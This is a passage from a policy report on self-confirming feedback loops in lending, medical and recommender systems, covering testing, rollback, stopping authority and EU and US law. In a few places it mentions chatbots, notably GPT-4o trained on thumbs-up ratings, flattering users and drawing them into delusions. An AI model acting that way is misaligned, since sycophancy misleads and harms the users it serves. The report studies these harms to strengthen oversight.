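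6. Test against an independent outcome measure. The bank can charge randomly chosen applicants the standard rate and compare defaults, counting loans that it extended to avoid a default. About 200 people per group would be enough to distinguish 20% from 10%. Distinguishing 11.1% from 10% would take about 12,000 per group, so the bank could confirm a large improvement long before it could rule out remaining harm. The test should include new applicants. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, show that in the worst case existing users fulfil a model's predictions while the wider population defeats them.

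7. Release the repaired system in stages. Each stage should last long enough for harm to appear and include at least two retrainings. The losses that Vaid and colleagues found came after one or two, and Hardt's check needs two. The evidence for staging is indirect. Adam and colleagues recommend rehearsing a series of updates on held-back data and choosing the settings that do best over the whole series. A small first stage can still miss a loop that needs many users, such as drivers crowding onto the same shortcut.

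8. Help the people harmed. At a default rate of 20%, 2,000 of 10,000 borrowers default, and 1,000 of them would have repaid without the surcharge. Nobody can tell which 1,000. If the bank compensated only people who could prove their case, it would pay almost no one. It could instead refund the surcharge to everyone who paid it and ask credit agencies to correct the files. This is the step with the least evidence behind it. Waiting for complaints would miss borrowers who blame themselves, just as it would miss chatbot users who still believe what the chatbot told them.

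### What remains after the system stops

A rollback may not undo all of a model's effects immediately. Someone who defaults can lose a job or a flat, which makes another default more likely. If 40% of one year's excess defaults carried over to the next, and the bank scrapped its surcharge, the default rate would fall from 20% to 14% in the first year and 11.6% in the second. Under the theory in *Performative Prediction*, a rollback would undo everything, because the theory assumes that the same model always produces the same data. Some newer research allows for populations that adjust gradually.

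Vaid and colleagues warn that hospitals permanently archive data that a model has influenced, and that later developers may use the data without knowing about that influence. In one of their simulations, a model warned of kidney injury, and the researchers then trained a second model to predict death. Kidney injury was linked to 404 of the 1,074 deaths in the training data. When half of the correct warnings succeeded, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the data. Preventing those deaths would be good for patients, but their absence from the data made the second model less accurate. Removing the kidney model afterwards would not restore the missing information.

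Correcting a system doesn't undo the habits people formed in response to it. X's users kept following the accounts its algorithm had shown them, even when their feed was chronological. Freelancers who expect rejection won't know that a lender has changed its rules unless someone tells them. Doctors may keep withholding radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours because they have done so for years.

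Institutions are probably the slowest to recover. By the time the hospital withdraws its radiotherapy model, it may have sold a machine, cut staff and written the model's cut-off into its guidelines. The hospital can stop the software in an afternoon, but reopening the service could take years and needs its own budget.

### Who can stop a profitable system?

A system in a self-confirming loop looks best when it most needs to be stopped, so the team should write down its stopping rule before launch and base it on something other than the success score. The bank's rule might be that if borrowers on risk-based rates default three percentage points more often than randomly chosen borrowers on the standard rate, the bank freezes retraining that day and returns to the standard rate within a week.

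The strength of evidence needed to pause a model depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose pausing for a week costs the bank $200,000, and running a harmful model for a week costs borrowers $2 million. Pausing is then worthwhile if the chance that the model is harmful is above 10%. If the pause also cost borrowers $800,000 in delayed loans, the threshold would be 50%. A manager who counted only the bank's money would never pause, because the harm falls on borrowers.

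Staff who have seen several false alarms may also ignore the next warning. One answer is to match the response to the strength of the evidence, so that weak evidence could justify a freeze on retraining but only strong evidence would justify withdrawing the system. Adam and colleagues note that even a freeze can't last forever in medicine, because patients and treatments change.

Fybish and Susnjak offer a grid for deciding how much attention a system needs, based on whether the strength of the model's influence and the severity of the consequences are low, medium or high. The bank's model would score high on both, so it should have a sensitive trigger. The ratings depend on judgement, though, and a team that wants to launch may rate its own system too low.

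The power to stop the system should belong to someone whose pay doesn't depend on its score. That person needs the technical means to stop it without asking the product team, even on a weekend, and a second person should have to agree before it restarts. The case of OpenAI's uneasy GPT-4o testers showed that a chance to voice doubts is not enough. A hospital that licenses a model also needs a contract that lets it switch the model off or keep an older version. There is little evidence about which of these arrangements works best, and any authority inside a company lasts only as long as management allows it.

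### When people want the system back

OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o shows that users may resist the withdrawal of a model. The company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers objected, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model. It announced the final retirement on 29 January 2026 and withdrew the model on 13 February.

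OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o because its successors were better and few people used it, so the retirement was not an attempt to correct a loop. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, which is still 100,000 people for every 100 million users. The percentage may also understate demand, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers.

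Eight months after GPT-4o was withdrawn, some of its supporters were still campaigning to save it. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), quotes a supporter who said the campaign was not stubbornness, delusion or illness. Another valued the model's ability to follow jokes and tone in live video.

It is hard to know how much weight such protests deserve. GPT-4o had a reputation for pleasing people, so attachment to it could be a sign of dependence, but it could equally mean that the model was useful or good company. People also protest about other models. When OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 in November 2026, users called the change painful and the replacement inferior (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*).

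A company could learn more by withdrawing a model from users in random order over several months. It could compare the sleep, work and social lives of people who had lost the model with those of people who still had it. That would be reasonable for a routine retirement, but not if the company already had good evidence of serious harm.

The withdrawal of a harmful model is difficult to time, because a long notice period prolongs the harm and a sudden withdrawal may be hardest on the people who depend on the model most. A company could close the model to new users immediately, give existing users a short deadline and a copy of their conversations, and have staff ready to help anyone in distress.

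Some people may depend on a model without knowing it. GPT-4o remained available to other companies' software after it left ChatGPT. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), a post on a small technology blog, reports that this access ends in January 2027 and warns website owners that their plug-ins may use the smaller GPT-4o mini.

The campaigners now propose that OpenAI publish the retired model's weights so that people can run it themselves. This would meet their needs at little cost to the company. But OpenAI couldn't withdraw or repair copies running on other people's computers if it later found that the model was harming users.

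## What does the law require?

Most of the safeguards described so far are voluntary. The European Union's AI Act is unusual in mentioning feedback loops by name, but most of its requirements apply only to *high-risk* AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as scoring credit, screening job applicants or marking exams. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product, such as a medical device, that is regulated under the laws listed in Annex I.

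### One sentence about feedback loops

The rule on feedback loops is one sentence in Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act (European Commission, *Article 15*). It applies to high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate or minimize the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and take appropriate measures against any loops that remain. The article doesn't specify how to look for a loop or how much risk is acceptable.

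A self-confirming loop could satisfy some of the article's other requirements. A high-risk system must perform consistently throughout its life, and its instructions must state the system's accuracy. The radiotherapy model's AUC rose as more patients died, so a hospital that compared the new AUC with the one in the instructions would have been reassured.

### Four cases that test its reach

The bank that charges risky borrowers more and retrains its model every year is doing credit scoring, which is on the high-risk list, but it is unclear whether its model "continues to learn". On a narrow reading, the phrase covers only systems that update themselves while running. That would exclude the bank, which replaces one fixed model with another. A broader reading covers any system that learns from data its own use produced. This fits the rule's purpose better, because the surcharge causes defaults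 whether the bank retrains nightly or yearly.

The word "input" may also not cover training data, because the Act defines input data as what a system uses to produce an output and defines training data separately. A court would probably include training data, since a rule about systems that learn would achieve little if it ignored what they learn from. In any case, Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to check their datasets for harmful bias, especially where outputs influence later inputs, whether or not the system keeps learning.

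The second case is an agent whose memory changes while its weights stay the same. Its past actions go straight into its next prompt, which fits the words "outputs influencing input" better than retraining does. The developer could still argue that the model itself has learned nothing since release. The rule doesn't cover the refund agent either way, because ordinary customer service isn't a high-risk use. But whether a changing memory counts as learning would matter for a high-risk agent, such as one that screens job applicants and keeps notes on which choices please recruiters.

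Third, the harm may not involve bias. Once refitted, the radiotherapy model makes no systematic error, but patients are harmed because they lose treatment. The words "possibly biased" lower the certainty required but don't extend the sentence to other kinds of harm. The developer would have to rely on Article 9, which requires a continuing process for managing foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

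Article 15 doesn't cover a general chatbot unless its developer intends it for a high-risk use, so it doesn't apply to the thumbs-up loop in GPT-4o, one of the best-documented examples. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but it doesn't mention feedback loops.

Patrol forecasts may be outside too. The law-enforcement uses in Annex III mostly concern assessments of individual people, whereas software like PredPol ranks places.

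### Monitoring, correction and incident reports

Three further duties don't depend on bias or on learning after release:

- **Monitoring (Article 72).** The developer of a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life, following a written plan.
- **Correction (Article 20).** A developer with reason to think the system breaks the rules must immediately fix, disable, withdraw or recall it. If the system endangers people, the developer must also investigate the cause and tell the authorities.
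- **Serious incidents (Article 73).** These include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of fundamental-rights law. The developer must report one once it establishes a link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The usual deadline is 15 days after learning of the incident, or ten for a death.

The incident rule works better for a machine that injures someone than for a feedback loop. Nobody can tell which of the patients who died without radiotherapy would have lived with it, and each death matches the system's forecast. The developer will probably never suspect a link between the system and the deaths unless its monitoring plan includes a comparison with patients who got radiotherapy.

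These duties are also later than the original Act promised. In July 2026 the EU adopted the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed much of the high-risk regime because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready:

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Monitoring and incident reports | 2 August 2026, on paper |
| Commission guidance on monitoring plans | Due by 2 September 2027 |
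| Feedback loops, risk management and correction, for uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties, for AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The first row is misleading because the monitoring duties in Articles 72 and 73 probably have little to apply to before December 2027. Those articles are in a different chapter from the postponed rules, so their date didn't change, but the rules that decide which systems are high-risk were postponed. National authorities gained their enforcement powers in August 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), though only in countries that have set those authorities up.

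The gap is larger for older systems. A private company's high-risk system that is on the market before the rules for it take effect stays exempt until the company significantly changes its design. The bank could launch its model in 2026, retrain it every year with the same design, and argue that it is still exempt, even though retraining would make the loop worse. Regulators might reject that argument, but the amended text leaves room for it.

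Under strict conditions, the amendments also allow, but do not require, developers and users of other AI systems to process sensitive personal data to look for bias where outputs influence later inputs. For medical devices and other regulated products, the Commission may limit specific duties, including those in Article 15, where existing product law protects people equally well.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, now supervises AI systems built into the largest platforms, along with many systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. It can order a company to keep all the data and documents needed for an investigation. This new power could help investigators by preserving logs that a hurried rollback might overwrite.

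### What the largest platforms must do

The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers fewer companies but a broader range of harms. Article 34 requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess the systemic risks of their services, including how their recommender systems contribute to them. They must do this at least once a year, and before launching features likely to critically affect those risks. The risks include serious harm to physical or mental well-being, so a regulator doesn't have to show bias. Article 35 requires the companies to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks. Article 37 requires yearly independent audits, in which auditors have mostly checked documents.

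The most useful word in this requirement is "effective." Isola argues that a measure against rabbit holes is effective only if it makes harmful runs of similar videos less frequent and shorter. In its 2025 assessment, TikTok reported how many people used its tools but didn't report what effect the tools had. It also gave a single set of ratings to a group of risks that included repetition, dangerous challenges and social comparison, so readers couldn't tell how serious it thought repetition was.

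These duties now extend to the chatbot ChatGPT, which the Commission designated a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission considers it a "hybrid service", which responds to prompts partly by searching the web. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

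*What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) puts the number of search users at 159.1 million and describes the new duties as applying to ChatGPT's search function. This leaves unclear whether the duties cover ordinary conversations, in which a chatbot could flatter someone into a delusion over three weeks without searching for anything. However, under the 2026 amendments, the DSA's risk assessments and audits are the starting point for checking AI systems of this kind under the AI Act.

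### The case against TikTok

The Commission opened its DSA case against TikTok in February 2024, and three of its sets of preliminary findings came in 2026.

The February findings concerned addictive design. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender among the problem features. SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA* reports that the Commission thought TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss and its parental controls took too much time and skill to set up. The Commission wanted TikTok to disable features such as infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and adapt the recommender.

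In July the Commission found that TikTok wasn't protecting minors well enough. MediaPost's *TikTok Safety Policies For Minors Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) mentions cyberbullying and predatory behaviour among the risks.

The findings of 6 November deal most directly with a feedback loop. The Commission says the For You feed treats repeated viewing as a sign of interest. If someone keeps watching videos about weight loss, the feed recommends more of them, even if they watch because the subject distresses them. Pressing "not interested" may not stop this, because the algorithm gives viewing time priority over that choice. The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok’s algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026) lists possible effects including anxiety, lower self-esteem and worsening eating disorders.

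In this report's terms, viewing time is both the system's success score and the signal fed back into the system, but it doesn't measure the harm.

Investigators deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day". *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that psychologists, psychiatrists and system-design specialists helped them study about 20,000 videos. The investigators also obtained internal documents and data, but an official said they hadn't needed the exact algorithm. They concluded that TikTok's method for spacing out similar videos was ineffective and that refreshing the feed helped only briefly.

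The Commission wants TikTok to:

1. rely more on what users explicitly say they want
2. stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations
3. make its controls easier to find and use
4. test the algorithm regularly

The second change would break the return path, so it would go further than another warning or button. It wouldn't remove every risk, because a teenager with an eating disorder may explicitly ask for dieting videos, and likes and follows could carry some of the same information as viewing time. The fourth change therefore matters as much as the second, provided that TikTok tests for long runs of harmful videos and not only for retention.

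TikTok rejects the findings. A spokesperson called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said users have direct and intuitive control over what they see, according to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026). Outsiders can't easily judge the dispute because the Commission keeps its specific testing methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them. TikTok can reply in writing and can examine the Commission's file, which contains more of the evidence than the public has seen.

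If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Stokel-Walker takes this to mean the turnover of the parent company, ByteDance, which reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025. The maximum fine would be about $11 billion on that figure. ByteDance doesn't publish its revenue, and an actual fine could be much smaller.

The Commission doesn't appear to have taken any further formal step by early December 2026. In *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie counts five sets of preliminary findings against TikTok, says they have had no far-reaching consequences so far, and argues that the Commission could already intervene. However, the part of the case on advertising transparency ended in binding commitments in December 2025.

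Campaigners would prefer general rules to a long case against each company. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, calls for binding design standards, citing Amnesty International's research on how the feed led children towards depressive and suicidal videos. The Commission has already proposed one such rule. Its KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Officials told Martin that the TikTok investigation directly inspired the rule. The word "solely" could greatly weaken it, since a platform might comply by adding one survey question and leaving the rest of its ranking unchanged.

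### Approving medical updates in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical AI as a device. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which is slow for a model that needs regular retraining. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 describes three parts:

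1. A description of the planned changes.
2. A protocol for making them, covering the data, the retraining, the tests an update must pass and how it will reach users.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the protocol controls those risks.

The manufacturer can then make the planned updates without returning to the FDA each time. Similarly, the EU's AI Act doesn't require a new assessment for changes that the developer specified at the first one.

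Suppose the radiotherapy model had an approved plan for yearly refitting that required an AUC of at least 0.65 on last year's patients and forecasts within five percentage points of actual survival. The refitted model would meet both requirements, with an AUC of 0.70 and no calibration error, so following the plan would produce the update that hides the harm.

The FDA could prevent this by requiring a different test, such as survival compared with patients treated under the old policy. A plan is valuable because it lets someone outside the company ask for such a test before launch. But a plan covers changes to the model, and the first deaths in this example happened because doctors changed how they used the model, which had not itself changed. Also, some software that only advises clinicians, and lets them check the basis for its advice, isn't a medical device under US law.

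### Chatbots and addictive design in US law

The main American rules on chatbots come from the states. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's SB 243 followed on 1 January 2026. Both require a companion chatbot's operator to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind certain users that they are talking to a machine. In California, people harmed by a violation can also sue. From July 2027, operators there must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services.

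That count is an ambiguous measure of safety, since it could rise because a chatbot makes more people desperate, detects distress better, or has more users. Neither law requires an operator to test whether training on user approval makes a chatbot sycophantic.

California's SB 976 forbids platforms to give children an "addictive feed" unless a parent consents. The law defines this as a feed that selects posts using information about the user, with exceptions that include some choices users make explicitly. In September 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block most of the law. So far platforms have had to act only when they actually know a user is a child, but a requirement to determine users' ages is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Like the Commission's demand about viewing time, the law targets the return path and applies whether or not anyone has measured harm.

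Plaintiffs can challenge product designs in court even when no statute mentions them. Section 230, a federal law, shields platforms from most claims over what their users post, so plaintiffs usually challenge the product's design. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed, including product-liability claims about the app's design, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed that ruling.

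In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said their apps had addicted her as a child. The verdict doesn't bind other courts, but it shows that such a claim can succeed at trial. TikTok recently settled a case in Alabama. EU officials told Martin that the settlement's terms did "not go as deep" into TikTok's recommender as their own case.

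### Which of these would have caught the loop?

The regimes differ most in what they make a developer measure:

| Regime | What the developer must measure | Would it catch a loop whose score looks good? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15(4) | Bias in outputs that return as input | Possibly for the lender that rejects freelancers, but not for the radiotherapy model |
| AI Act, monitoring | Performance, as set out in the developer's own plan | Only if the plan includes an independent outcome measure |
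| Digital Services Act | Systemic risks, and whether measures against them work | Yes, if the regulator looks beyond the company's figures |
| FDA change-control plan | Whether each planned update passes agreed tests | Only if the tests include patients' outcomes |
| California's SB 243 | Referrals to crisis services | Probably not |
| US lawsuits | Nothing in advance | Only after someone suspects harm and sues |

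Judging by the TikTok case, the DSA comes closest. TikTok had identified the risk of repetition itself, but supported its rating with numbers that couldn't reveal that risk. The Commission looked at the sequence of videos instead. This took more than two and a half years and a team with access to internal documents. Few regulators could do the same for a lender or a hospital. The refund agent's company would face none of these measurement duties.

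None of the regimes explicitly requires a holdout group, which is often the best way to find such a loop. Companies can also misuse holdout groups, as an American case shows. Chase Nasca, 16, died by suicide in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. According to Martin, an internal TikTok review reported by Bloomberg found that he had been in a control group of about 10% of users. TikTok had excluded this group from changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. US senators demanded answers from the company in August 2026.

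Nobody can know whether those changes would have saved him. A law that required holdouts without limiting their size and purpose could produce more groups like TikTok's, but banning holdouts would make it harder to discover that a safety feature didn't work.
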